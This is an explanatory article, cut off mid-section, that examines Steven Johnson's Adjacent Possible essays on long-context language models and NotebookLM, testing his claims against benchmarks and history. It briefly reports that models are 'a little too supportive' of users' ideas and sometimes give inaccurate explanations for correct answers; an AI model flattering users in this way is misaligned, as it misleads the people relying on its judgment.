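# Steven Johnson's Adjacent Possible essays on AI and long context

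## Steven Johnson, his newsletter and the models he writes about

Steven Johnson is an American author of popular books on the history of science and innovation. Since the summer of 2022 he has also worked at Google, where he helped start NotebookLM, a research tool that answers questions from documents the user has chosen. Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026. Johnson writes about language models in his newsletter, *Adjacent Possible*, and in one long essay on its own site. A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. His main claim is that these models became useful to researchers and writers largely because they can now take in far more of what a user gives them.

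### The books and the phrase

Between 2010 and 2016 Johnson published *Where Good Ideas Come From*, *How We Got to Now* and *Wonderland*, which he regards as a trilogy on how innovations come about. He has also written about cholera in Victorian London (*The Ghost Map*) and the increase in human lifespan (*Extra Life*). His fourteenth book, *The Infernal Machine* (2024), is about anarchist bombers and the early forensic detectives who pursued them. He uses it in several of his experiments with AI.

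The newsletter's name comes from the complexity scientist Stuart Kauffman. Johnson made the phrase popular by using it for an opening chapter of *Where Good Ideas Come From*. *The Ecology of Thought*, a review of the book in The Chronicle of Higher Education, lists it among several ideas he took from evolutionary biology. The adjacent possible is the limited set of ways in which an evolving system, biological or cultural, can change at a given moment. In *Welcome to Steven Johnson’s newsletter, Adjacent Possible*, Johnson compares it to the legal moves available midway through a chess game. Nobody could have invented the microwave oven in 1650, for example, but it had become possible by the middle of the twentieth century. He promises subscribers an optimist's view of innovation, but also asks how people can keep good ideas "from turning against us".

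### From a magazine article to Google

In the spring of 2022, *The New York Times Magazine* published Johnson's article on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. The article ran to almost ten thousand words and took him about seven months. His Adjacent Possible post about it for subscribers, *The Writing On The Wall*, has the same title as the printed article and lists its four themes: how a model learns by repeatedly guessing missing words; whether this can produce any real understanding of the world; whether the training text makes bias and fabrication inevitable; and what kind of organisation should release such a technology. He also referred readers to sceptics, including Gary Marcus, who doubts the long-term potential of the whole approach in his book *Rebooting AI*.

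The post included a test that he had left out of the magazine. Some years earlier, the journalist John Seabrook had given GPT-2, the previous model, the first paragraph of an old *New Yorker* profile of Ernest Hemingway to continue. GPT-2's version included a red-bearded Hemingway and "a puddle of red gravy". Johnson gave GPT-3 the same paragraph and got a smooth account of a trip to New York, with breakfast at the Algonquin and an evening at the Stork Club. He called the improvement undeniable, and added that the model had presumably made up the details. A single prompt is weak evidence for a trend, but he was right that the models were improving.

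In the same post he asked readers to imagine a version of GPT-3 trained only on what they had read and written over a lifetime, which they could draw on while writing something new. NotebookLM, the product he went on to build, is close to what he described. He said on the podcast Future Around & Find Out that Google Labs, Google's unit for experimental products, recruited him with a cold call. He was fifty-four and had never had a regular job, apart from a few startups of his own. The podcast lists him as co-founder and editorial director of NotebookLM. He does not write code. By his own account in Adjacent Possible's *Revenge Of The Humanities*, he applied his training as a writer to the product's core prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model) and its general "voice", and the engineers built the rest.

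### Tokens, windows and grounding

In 2022, Johnson imagined a model trained on the user's reading. NotebookLM instead supplies that reading as context to a model that is already trained, and this difference shows up in everything he has written since.

A model reads text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It stores what it retains from training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This store is usually called parametric memory, but Johnson calls it long-term memory. The context window, which he calls short-term memory, is the amount of text the model can consider at one time, including the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. Johnson (2024) writes in *You Exist In The Long Context* that GPT-3's window held just over 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words; two years later Google had a Gemini model with a window of two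 million tokens. Long context means a window of at least several hundred thousand tokens, large enough for one or more whole books.

Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat early and asks a model how much notice she has to give, without supplying the lease. The model has only its parametric memory, which does not contain her lease, so it answers with what leases commonly require, a month or perhaps two. The answer reads well but may be wrong for her. She then pastes in the lease, which is 6,000 words or about 8,000 tokens, and asks again. The clause requiring ninety days' written notice is now in the context window, so the model can quote it. Its parameters have not changed, so if she starts a new conversation without the lease, the model will again have to rely on what leases commonly require.

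Her second question is an example of source grounding, in which the model answers from documents the user has chosen, usually with citations to the passages. Her lease would have been too long for GPT-3's window. The usual workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program first searches the documents for passages that seem relevant and places only those in the window. The answer then depends on what the search finds. If a rider at the back of the lease shortens the notice period under the heading "early release" and the search misses it, the tenant gets a wrong answer with an accurate citation to the ninety-day clause. With the whole lease in the window, the model has the rider's text, though it may still miss it.

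Johnson treats source grounding and RAG as nearly the same thing. The distinction matters because NotebookLM has relied on more than a long window. In Adjacent Possible's *In The Context Of Long Context*, from November 2024, he put the window at 1.5 million words and said that "various other tricks" raised the effective capacity to 25 million. A notebook that size is nearly seventeen times as large as the window, so the model can process only part of it at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *NotebookLM’s automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, described the product as effectively a RAG system that ordinary users can set up themselves. A good answer from a large notebook may therefore depend as much on the search as on the length of the window.

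Grounding does not guarantee a correct answer either. Google's *Introducing NotebookLM* said only that grounding seemed to reduce the risk of "hallucinations", statements a model makes up, and advised users to check replies against the original documents.

### From Tailwind to Gemini Notebook

Users of the product open a notebook, add sources (documents, pasted text, links to web pages) and ask questions about them. The replies include citations that link to the source passages, and users can read the full text of each source beside the conversation. The product can also turn the sources into quizzes, slide decks, diagrams of their main themes and spoken conversations.

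Johnson described how NotebookLM began in his Adjacent Possible essay *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*. By October 2022 a small group at Labs had a prototype, which a colleague code-named Tailwind, and Google previewed it at its I/O conference in May 2023. Branding consultants proposed names that the team found too evocative. Johnson wanted plain "Notebook", but the team could hardly justify a name in the style of Google Maps or Google Docs for a product with no users. Labs had just launched an experiment called MusicLM, so in late May he suggested NotebookLM in an email, adding that Google could drop the "LM" if the product ever took off.

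Google began using the new name that July, when it admitted the first users from a waiting list. In December 2023 it dropped the list and opened the product, now running on its Gemini Pro model, to everyone in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Google launches its ultimate Gemini-powered writing assistant NotebookLM* (2023). In *NotebookLM adds more than a dozen new features*, product manager Raiza Martin still called it experimental. NotebookLM expanded to more than 200 countries and territories in June 2024.

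Wide public attention came in September 2024 with Audio Overviews, a feature that turns a user's sources into a podcast-style conversation of about ten minutes between two artificial hosts. Johnson explained in *Scientific American*'s "Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?" that another team at Google had developed the audio but had no product to put it in. Clips spread on TikTok, and late-night television hosts mentioned the feature in their monologues. Johnson says it drew so much attention because it was many people's first experience of an AI that could draw on their own documents.

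On 16 July 2026 Google did drop the "LM". In *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, Josh Woodward (2026), the vice president who runs Labs, wrote that more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations use the product. He did not give the period over which Google counts a user. Johnson's figure of about a billion notebooks is a running total over three years. It would come to more than thirty notebooks for each of those people, so it probably includes many that somebody opened once and left. Both the user and notebook figures are Google's own. The renamed product remains separate from the Gemini chatbot, though notebooks now work in both. Google has also begun to give each notebook a cloud computer on which the model can write and run code.

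Johnson has a commercial interest in what he argues. Google employs him to build the tool whose usefulness he describes, and he sells newsletter subscriptions that include a notebook made with it. In August 2026, Johnson and Houghteling (2026) announced in *Expert Intelligence*, on Google's blog, that users could add the kind of ebooks they buy from Google Play Books to a notebook. Johnson has written fourteen books, so this gives him a further stake. He is open about all this, but his reports that the product improved his own research call for the same caution as any maker's testimonial.

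### The essays in order

After the 2022 article, Johnson's next substantial piece on the subject was "Writing at the Speed of Thought", which accompanied the American launch in December 2023. Three posts followed in 2024. *Revenge Of The Humanities*, on 7 June, argued that clear prose had become a technical skill, since people now instruct the most important software of the day in ordinary language. "Listening to the Algorithm", on 13 September, introduced Audio Overviews. *In The Context Of Long Context*, on 21 November, is easy to confuse with the longer essay it accompanies, *You Exist In The Long Context*, which had appeared on its own site a day earlier. The essay opens with a playable detective game that a model runs from the text of *The Infernal Machine*. Johnson could not get the game to work inside a newsletter, so he and his son built a separate site for it. The newsletter post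 explains how the essay came about and reprints its closing paragraphs.

In 2025 Johnson turned to historians and libraries. In "Machine Readable", published on 25 June, he discussed using NotebookLM to explore a possible book on the California Gold Rush and asked whether such tools would weaken the reading of primary sources. In the subtitle of "Magic Cards and Knowledge Bottles", published on 24 July, he asked whether AI could provide an enhanced version of the "digital librarians" that people first imagined almost half a century ago.

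Adjacent Possible's *The Architecture Of Ideas* presents a public notebook of about two dozen of Johnson's articles and interviews on creative work. It dates from 2026, since he wrote that September that he had shared the notebook "earlier this year", and from before the middle of July, since it still uses the name NotebookLM. Adjacent Possible's *Cognitive Uploading*, his reply to the fear that AI makes people think less, is from about June. It says that Berkeley's law school had restricted students' use of AI "just a few weeks ago", and the school announced that policy on 21 May, according to California Courts' *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). *Notebooks And The Extended Mind* reported NotebookLM's renaming in July. On 21 September, Johnson (2026) introduced the ebook feature in *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, using his own trilogy as the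 example of what the earlier notebook had lacked.

### What Johnson leaves out

Johnson limits himself to present uses of AI and tells his readers so. In the 2024 essay he asks them to put aside the debates over machine sentience and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In *Machine Readable* he asks them to do the same with mass job loss and superintelligence, arguing that after more than two years of consumer products it should be possible to see what AI is good for today. He wrote in 2024 that language models "almost certainly" have no consciousness or self-awareness, and in July 2026 he still thought it unlikely that they were on the verge of it. He gives no argument for this view and mostly uses it to turn to a question he finds more pressing, how to build tools that extend a person's own thinking.

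This matters little when the question is whether a model can find and explain a passage in a long book, but it matters more when Johnson makes predictions. In the 2024 essay, he predicts that a model that knows a company's thousand most important documents will take "another seat at the table" without replacing the employees' expertise. He does not support this claim about jobs, a subject he would put aside the following year.

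His list of worries has also become shorter since he joined Google. Two of the four themes in the 2022 article were bias and misinformation, and who should be trusted to release the technology. In *Revenge Of The Humanities* he still mentions such questions, as work the humanities prepare people for, but he does not pursue them. In 2025 and 2026 the danger he discusses at length is that students and scholars will let a machine do their reading and thinking. A university teacher commenting on *Cognitive Uploading* did not think this was the biggest problem, and asked whether the companies had paid the authors whose work the models depend on, and whether the technology respects privacy and the environment.

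## The argument that a larger short-term memory made models useful

In his long essay of November 2024, Johnson argues that people who follow AI pay too much attention to parameters and training data, and that the growth of the context window did more to make models useful. By his account, early models could take in so little new text that they behaved like someone with amnesia, and ChatGPT caught on because a larger window let it keep track of a conversation. He says that once the window could hold a book, a model could answer from the text itself and follow a plot from beginning to end. He adds that many early critics of language models were unknowingly criticizing small windows.

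### Two growth rates

GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-4 was rumoured to have about ten times as many as GPT-3, so Johnson counts a thousandfold increase in four years. The context window also grew about a thousandfold, from just over 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to two million in Gemini, and he says this took only two years.

Two years is too short a period because he starts counting in 2022, and GPT-3 already had that window when it came out in 2020, according to *The Context Length Observation* (2023), a short history of OpenAI's window sizes. It would be fairer to start both counts with GPT-2, whose window was 1,024 tokens. On that basis, the window grew about two-thousandfold in five years, or by a factor of about 4.5 a year, while the number of parameters grew by a factor of more than 5.5 a year.

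Johnson is right that context windows grew quickly in the last part of the period he describes. OpenAI's went from 8,192 tokens to 128,000 within 2023, and Google's reached two million the year after. But growth has since slowed. Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context* says that the company's current flagship models have context windows of up to a million tokens, and AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Character and Word Limits* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 through OpenAI's API. These limits are five to eight times what Anthropic and OpenAI offered in mid-2024, and about half of what Google offered then.

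### Henry Molaison

Johnson illustrates the effect of a small context window with the story of Henry Molaison, known in scientific papers during his lifetime as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, including some of the hippocampus, to stop his epileptic seizures. The seizures eased, but Molaison could form almost no new memories. He could recall who had won the 1948 World Series and chat pleasantly, but he lost track of the conversation after a few exchanges. The psychologist Brenda Milner worked with him for many years, yet every time she walked into the room it was as though they had never met. Johnson says talking to GPT-3 was like this. He describes ChatGPT, with its larger short-term memory, as Molaison's story in reverse.

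The comparison is flawed because Molaison's short-term memory was intact, as Johnson himself says. Molaison had lost the ability to turn short-term memories into lasting ones, and a larger context window expands short-term memory without adding that ability. A model with a two-million-token window still loses a manuscript as soon as the user opens a new conversation without it, so in this respect it is as much like Molaison as GPT-3 was.

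NotebookLM works more like a file of notes that Molaison might have read before each meeting. That is good enough for many purposes. A tenant does not care whether a model retains her lease or processes it again each time. The difference matters more when the useful knowledge builds up over months of working together, because somebody then has to decide what goes in the file.

### Why ChatGPT caught on

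Johnson writes that the excitement after ChatGPT's launch was "more a product of the context window expanding" than of any advance in general intelligence. He puts ChatGPT's window at 8K tokens, four times the size of GPT-3's. He explains that OpenAI used the extra room to include the earlier turns of the conversation with each new question.

He dates ChatGPT's launch to December 2022. It was on 30 November, but this small error matters less than the size of the context window. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described gpt-3.5-turbo as the same model that ChatGPT used. That June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) put the standard version's context window at 4K tokens. That figure is for the API, and OpenAI could have given the app a larger window.

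The evidence from users is mixed but leans towards the lower number. *ChatGPT* (2023), a guide for students, describes a test in which its author asked ChatGPT to remember the word "ampersand" and then pasted in filler text. ChatGPT could repeat the word after a short block but not after one of 4,098 tokens. Pike (2023), in *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, gives a similar limit of about 3,000 words but reports no test of his own. However, a user on OpenAI's forum reported in *13,000 tokens back* that ChatGPT could still recite the opening of a very long conversation, and *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limit* puts the likely range at 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The window therefore probably doubled rather than quadrupled. Pike notes that OpenAI had already doubled it for GPT-3 in 2022.

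The obvious rival explanation is that training made the models useful. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI (2022) reported that it trained ChatGPT on conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Others ranked alternative replies from the model, a second program learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that this program scored highly.

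OpenAI had used nearly the same method on an earlier model, InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. So better use of the context window helped GPT-3, but the extra training helped a good deal more.

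Four of ChatGPT's makers gave much the same account in interviews with Heaven (2023) for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before the launch. John Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. Liam Fedus said that the added conversational data had made a big difference.

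This supports half of Johnson's claim, since no leap in general ability explains the boom. But programmers had already had access to these models for most of a year, and the public took little notice. A free chat page and a model trained to converse are more likely causes, though Leike admitted that the team did not really know why ChatGPT spread as it did. The context window was necessary, since a conversation needs room for its earlier turns, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause.

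### Ted Chiang's blurry JPEG

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Chiang (2023) describes a German construction company that photocopied a floor plan in 2013. The plan showed three rooms with different areas. The copy looked sharp, but it gave all three areas as 14.13 square metres. To save space, the photocopier stored similar-looking patches of the page only once, and its software had treated the three labels as the same. Chiang argues that a language model compresses the web in a similar way, keeping the gist but losing the exact words and filling the gaps with plausible text, some of which is false.

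Johnson accepts that parametric memory is like a blurry copy, but says the comparison fails for text in the context window, where the model has the actual words. This is a good but partial reply to Chiang, who ends by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. Source grounding gives the original to both the model and the reader. However, the model still writes the answer, and it can misreport a text that it has in full. Johnson says that models are "far less likely" to hallucinate about supplied text but gives no figure.

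Johnson also does not address one of Chiang's arguments. Chiang thinks ChatGPT seems to understand its material because it rephrases, as a good student does. If it only quoted web pages word for word, people would see it as a slightly better search engine. On this view, supplying the exact text makes answers more accurate, but a fluent explanation of that text, as in Johnson's demonstrations, is still poor evidence of understanding.

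### The detective game

The essay opens with a game in which the player is Joseph Faurot, a New York detective who used the new science of fingerprinting to solve a break-in at a Soho loft in 1911. Gemini 1.5 Pro runs the game using Johnson's text and a 400-word prompt. The player has ten actions to identify the culprit and can win only by finding the fingerprints on a pane of glass, taking them to police headquarters and matching them to a man named Charles Crispi. The model must report how many actions remain after every turn and explain the history along the way. It must not give the fingerprints away too early or list possible actions unless the player asks. If the player strays, it should subtly steer events back towards what really happened.

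Johnson lists three skills that this takes:

- knowing the facts of the source while improvising new scenes that stay faithful to them
- keeping track of what the player knows, has learned and only suspects
- running the real chronology and the player's version side by side, with plausible ways back from one to the other

Johnson says that hosting such a game would take his full attention, even though he wrote the book. He has played it more than a dozen times and found it true to the central facts each time, but he offers no other evaluation. The officer at the scene is named Fitzpatrick in the essay but Fitzgerald in the prompt. Either the model took the right name from the text despite the prompt, or Johnson got it right himself when he wrote the essay.

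Johnson presents the game as a product of long context and speaks of transforming a 300-page book, but in the companion post on Adjacent Possible he says he built it from one chapter. Suppose that chapter has 8,000 words, and each of the ten turns adds 300 words from the model and 20 from the player. With the prompt, the total is 11,600 words, or about 15,500 tokens. This is less than one per cent of Gemini's two-million-token limit, and it would just have fitted into the 16K version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI announced in June 2023. He made another game, about the Cuban Missile Crisis, from a single Wikipedia article.

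So the game needs a context window several times the size of GPT-3's, but far smaller than a long-context model's. It also needs a model that can follow a dozen instructions at once over many turns, an ability that comes from training. Giving the same chapter and prompt to the 2023 model would show how much the larger window and the training each contributed, but Johnson does not report trying this.

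### The suitcase in the basement

For his other demonstration, in early 2024, Johnson gave the full manuscript of *The Infernal Machine* to an early version of Gemini with a million-token window. The text could not have been in the model's training data, because nobody had yet published the book or written about it. He asked the model to find four places where he hints at a future event without saying what it is, quote them, and explain the technique.

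Johnson reprints one of the four answers, which quotes a passage from the preface. In it, a cheap suitcase leans against a doorway in the basement of New York police headquarters, giving off "the quiet metronome of a ticking clock". According to Gemini, the passage makes the reader uneasy by leaving out what is in the suitcase, and it foreshadows the bombing of the headquarters, which comes two hundred pages later. Johnson finds this link the most astonishing part of the answer and attributes it to Gemini having the entire text in its context window.

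The quotation is solid evidence, because a model cannot reproduce a paragraph from an unpublished book unless it has the paragraph. The link to the bombing is much weaker evidence, because the preface nearly reveals it. A ticking suitcase is a common sign of a bomb in fiction, and this one sits under a police department that, as the same passage has just mentioned, had clashed with anarchists. A reader who stopped there would probably guess what was coming, although Johnson says that the sentences about the suitcase contain no obvious flag that something is missing. He also grants that some of the book's events would be in the training data, and a bombing at police headquarters could easily be one of them. The model's answer mentions no bomber, date or consequence that it could only have taken from the later chapter.

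One useful control would be to give the model only the preface and ask what the suitcase foreshadows. Another would be to change the manuscript so that the police find the bomb in time, and see whether the answer changes. Johnson describes neither. He says that Gemini could also have explained how the bomb got into the building. That would be a better test, since the preface does not cover those events, but he does not show an answer.

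He concludes from this exchange that the model is capable of "something very close to human understanding", without any inner life. He reasons that whether a reader notices the withheld information shows whether they have understood the passage.

Five months earlier, in *Revenge Of The Humanities*, Johnson had endorsed a different view. He quoted the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who considers it a category mistake to treat language models as intelligent agents. She calls them a cultural technology, like writing or print, that gives people access to what others know. She does not mean this as a put-down, since she thinks print changed the world more than any one new person could. Johnson added that models are not intelligent even in the ways that small children are, though they are already superhuman at summarising, translating and making associations.

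The two positions do not fully contradict each other. Gopnik was describing the models of 2024, and her remark that they do not go out and explore is less accurate now that models run their own searches. But her account easily explains the suitcase example. Many people have written about suspense and ticking bombs, and a model trained on their work can apply it to a new paragraph. That is association, which Johnson had already granted. To show near-human understanding, he needs a case where the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer and the model still interprets the book correctly.

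### Tests on whole books

Researchers have built tests of roughly that kind. In the older "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. Johnson rightly says that this test measures only a small part of what long context makes possible. He goes further and says that a long-context model "can see the entire haystack".

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had tested this five months before his essay. They asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims about the books, one true and one false, that differed in a single point of the story. Each model was given the full book, about 127,000 tokens on average, and judged each claim separately. A pair counted only if the model got both claims right, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind Johnson's game,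 scored 48.1%. Other readers of the same books checked a sample of 152 single claims and agreed with the labels on 148.

GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the basic needle test but got 40.2% on this one. Across models, accuracy averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough to reach a verdict and 41.6% when it took reasoning over the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues also found that models often gave inaccurate explanations for correct verdicts. This is a reason not to treat a good explanation, such as the one about the suitcase, as proof that the model has followed the plot.

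The result for Gemma-10M, a small model with two billion parameters, bears on Johnson's main argument. The model had the largest window in the test, ten million tokens, but scored 3.9%, far below chance. Johnson thinks of the parameters as a memory, but a model also uses them to process the text in its window. A weak model can therefore have a whole book in its window and do very little with it.

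These scores are now out of date. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a newer test, *SagaScale*, with 1,124 questions about 103 novels, the English ones averaging more than 250,000 tokens. They removed any question that one of four leading models could answer without the book. Most of the twelve models they tested, from 2025 and earlier, still struggled at such lengths, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, which is progress on the kind of task Johnson cares about.

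Newer models can still struggle to make full use of a text that fits easily into their context window. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Leading models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. GPT-6 has come out since and may do better.

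### Searching 25 million words

Johnson's image of the whole haystack applies only when everything is in the context window, and the largest notebooks do not fit. He describes NotebookLM as moving information in and out of the window, so some program has to choose what goes in.

In the simple version of RAG that Du and colleagues tested, a program cut each novel into pieces of 512 tokens and gave the model only the three that most resembled the question. That is 1,536 tokens, less than GPT-3 could hold. On books that fitted in the window, giving the model the full text beat this method by 10.9% on average. Letting the model search up to eight times, refining its query as it went, cut the gap to 4.4%.

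Karpinska and colleagues also found a gap. GPT-4o got 28.2% of the pairs right with five excerpts from the book, 49.7% with fifty, and 55.8% with the full text. Those scores cover different sets of books, because GPT-4o could read only the shorter ones whole. On a common set of pairs, it got 51.0% right with fifty excerpts and 58.2% with the full text, a slightly wider gap. So Johnson is right that whole texts are better when they fit, though a good search comes fairly close on many questions.

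Searching for similar text works less well for questions like the one Johnson put to Gemini. He asked where the author withholds information, and nothing in the suitcase passage resembles those words, so the search could easily miss it. Connecting the suitcase to the explosion also requires two passages two hundred pages apart. A model that can search repeatedly might find the suitcase and then look for a bomb, but only if something leads it to the suitcase first. Questions about what is absent are harder still. If a historian asks whether anyone in a thousand interviews disputes the official account, and the search returns thirty passages in which nobody does, the model can't tell whether anyone does in the other interviews. She would do better to put the interviews most likely to contain a dispute in a smaller notebook and have the model read them in full.

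## Finding ideas in a chosen collection of sources

A chatbot asked for a book idea about the California Gold Rush has only the question and its training to go on, so it will probably suggest something close to what many people have already written. In *Machine Readable*, Johnson says a model is very useful for exploring a project once he has explained who he is and what kind of book he is trying to write, and has put together a distinctive set of sources. Otherwise he expects its typical "average" response. He decides for himself which of the possibilities the model generates are any good.

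Johnson calls choosing, annotating and arranging the sources curation. He writes that every key idea in his Gold Rush research came from him or from the authors he had collected, and that the model was a "conduit" between them. A test should check whether the model brings him things he would otherwise have missed or found much later.

### Three projects

Johnson keeps much of what he has written and read in one notebook, which he calls "Everything". While thinking about short- and long-term memory for his 2024 essay, he asked the notebook's model whether it had anything to contribute, and it reminded him of Henry Molaison, whom he had first read about in the 1990s. Johnson credits the connection to both himself and the machine. He supplied the theme and the question, and the model found a matching case in his archive.

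The match was fairly easy, since Molaison is probably the most famous patient in the study of memory, and a chatbot without the notebook might well have named him too. The notebook may have helped more modestly, by returning something that had already interested Johnson. He still had to judge the match himself, and he kept the comparison even though Molaison's short-term memory was intact.

The Gold Rush case is stronger, because the model led Johnson to someone new. Wasik (2025) described the case in *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally*, for *The New York Times Magazine*. Johnson began with H. W. Brands's history *The Age of Gold* and an account by Lafayette Bunnell, who belonged to the militia that rode into the Yosemite Valley in 1851. He then added two public-domain accounts of the Native people the militia expelled. After introducing himself, he asked the model what the added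 accounts contained that the first two sources lacked. According to its answer, one of them, *The Ahwahneechees*, humanised its subjects with short biographies. The answer listed some of their names, including Maria Lebrado, granddaughter of the chief Teneiya.

Johnson asked for more and got nearly 600 words. Lebrado was one of 72 people whom the militia forced out in March 1851. She later married a man who ran a pack train, and in the 1920s a white historian "discovered" her and presented her as the last of the original Yosemite Indians. She went back to the valley when she was nearly ninety. Johnson thought of the film *Titanic* and imagined opening the book with her return before going back to her childhood. Lebrado's life was in the sources, and the model brought up her name when it compared four texts. Johnson chose the subject, looked for its Indigenous side, asked the question and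 saw the structure.

Anyone who read *The Ahwahneechees* would have come across her, but Johnson was still deciding what to read, and this gave him a reason to choose that book. The comparison is limited because he had read all of Brands's book but uploaded only the passages he had highlighted. A curator's choice of passages can easily create a gap that then appears in the model's output. The model's comment that *The Age of Gold* tended to treat the valley's people as a "tribal mass" largely described Johnson's highlights.

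In June 2025, Johnson was still unsure whether Lebrado would work as a major character. He had also tried a different structure, with the first chapter set a million years before the Gold Rush, the second 100,000 years before it, and so on. He had asked the model which events from his sources would go in each chapter. The biographer Stacy Schiff told Wasik that turning to AI for structure was like having somebody else eat your hot fudge sundae. Johnson partly agrees, because he thinks structure is one of the things he does best, but he says the model only helps him assemble the ingredients.

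In the third case, a podcast recording from June 2024, Johnson and the host, Dan Shipper, looked for a documentary idea about the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Johnson had filled a notebook mostly with interviews from NASA's oral history project, about 300,000 words by his count and 200,000 according to Shipper. He planned to show that the model could build a timeline and pick out useful passages. Shipper objected, in effect, that a Steven Johnson project needs a surprising scientific or technological connection, and suggested asking the model for one. The model went through Johnson's reading notes and found an unexpected story from history. By the end, it had written the opening lines of a script.

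In Adjacent Possible's *Revenge Of The Humanities*, Johnson gives Shipper most of the credit for driving the process. He does not say what the story was, and Shipper's notes don't describe it either, so readers have to trust that it was surprising. The recording also promoted features Google was just releasing.

*Inside the Pod* (Purohit, 2024) reports that Johnson had about 7,000 quotations from books, which he began collecting in 1999. In the same session, NotebookLM struggled to find any pattern in one batch of these quotations when it wrote its automatic summary. Johnson said the summaries work best when a source covers a single topic. The quotations became useful once Shipper asked for something specific, as Johnson's claim would predict.

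### What would never occur to one

Johnson is fond of the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". He thinks a good creative environment helps people have ideas that would not otherwise occur to them. In several of his routines with the model, he tries to find such ideas.

One way Johnson looks for ideas is to share a draft with the model and ask, "what am I missing?" The notebook holds his research, his notes and some of his earlier writing, so the model can suggest an angle he has not considered or remind him of a passage he has forgotten. Another way is to put early drafts in a notebook, add a dozen sources that are "vaguely in the same space", ask for ten surprising connections, and then read the new sources. In the interview published as Freethink's *Google AI exec*, he told an audience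 that he also often asks which fact in the material would most surprise him, given the information the model has about him.

This only partly gets around Schelling's problem. The model can point out what is in the sources but missing from the draft. Anything missing from both has to come from the model's training, which is where the average answers come from. Johnson chose most of the sources, so the notebook may also lack subjects that never occurred to him, unless he has the product search the web for more. A model asked for ten surprising connections will also usually produce ten, even if the material contains none.

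Johnson's third routine is testing a hunch before he spends much time on it. In the late 1990s he wondered whether ant colonies and cities had something useful in common. He spent months ordering books and visiting libraries before he was confident the idea was worth exploring, and it became his book *Emergence*. In Adjacent Possible's *Cognitive Uploading*, he says he can now test a similar idea in minutes with Deep Research, a feature that searches for sources and reports on them. He accepts that doing all the research oneself is more engaging, but says most people have no time for that, so they do nothing with their hunches.

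The value of a quick test for hunches depends on how often it is right. Suppose a writer has twenty hunches a year, two of them good, and time to research six properly. If she picks six at random, she will find 0.6 good ones on average. If a quick test passes 80% of the good hunches and 20% of the bad ones, it leaves an average of 1.6 good and 3.6 bad. She has time to research all of these, so she finds more than twice as many good ones. But a new idea may have little literature behind it, and a quick report could make it look unpromising. If the test passes good hunches no more often than bad ones, she again finds only 0.6. Johnson doesn't report how often his own quick tests were right or wrong.

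Johnson warns that the models are "a little too supportive", and he does not yet trust them to judge whether an approach is good. He advises asking them for criticism. One of the first prototypes he worked on at Google, called Contrarian, wrote a counterargument to any paragraph the user typed. Asking for criticism is a good way to find objections, but a model told to object will also object to good ideas, so the writer still has to decide whether the objections matter.

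### Who asks the question

In all three projects, a person asked the productive question. The historian Cohen (2026), in *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, thinks asking questions is the more important half of research. His example is Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper on how long the coast of Britain is. The answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the inlets, and thinking about this led Mandelbrot to fractal geometry. Cohen argues that a powerful language model in 1966, trained on everything written before that year, would not have been curious about the coastline. He describes current chatbots as answer machines and notes that people had posed the open mathematical problems AI had been solving.

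Cohen borrows from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that new questions come from repeatedly encountering anomalies, findings that do not fit existing theories. Cohen therefore wants tools that show scholars more anomalies. A library catalogue could display items that an ordinary search misses, or a program could read everything on a subject and report what nobody has studied. He also suggests letting a scholar upload a research brief instead of typing keywords.

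Johnson already does much of this. His draft serves as a research brief, and he asks "what am I missing?" to find what nobody has covered, at least within the notebook. The disagreement is smaller than Cohen's title suggests. In the Gold Rush case, however, Johnson had decided that the Indigenous perspective was missing before he asked the model anything. The model then helped him find a character to fill that gap.

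Johnson draws a lesson about education from the Apollo 1 session. He says Shipper's skill lay in working out the most useful thing to ask, given the sources, the model's abilities and the goal. He thinks skills like this are making a humanities education more valuable, but he does not know whether a humanities or an engineering background is better preparation for what Shipper did. That reservation is sensible, because one good session shows that asking well matters but gives very little evidence about where people learn to do it.

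### Experiments on generating ideas

Most research on AI and ideas has not studied Johnson's method. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covered 61 studies, and in 46 of them the model generated the ideas without human input at that stage.

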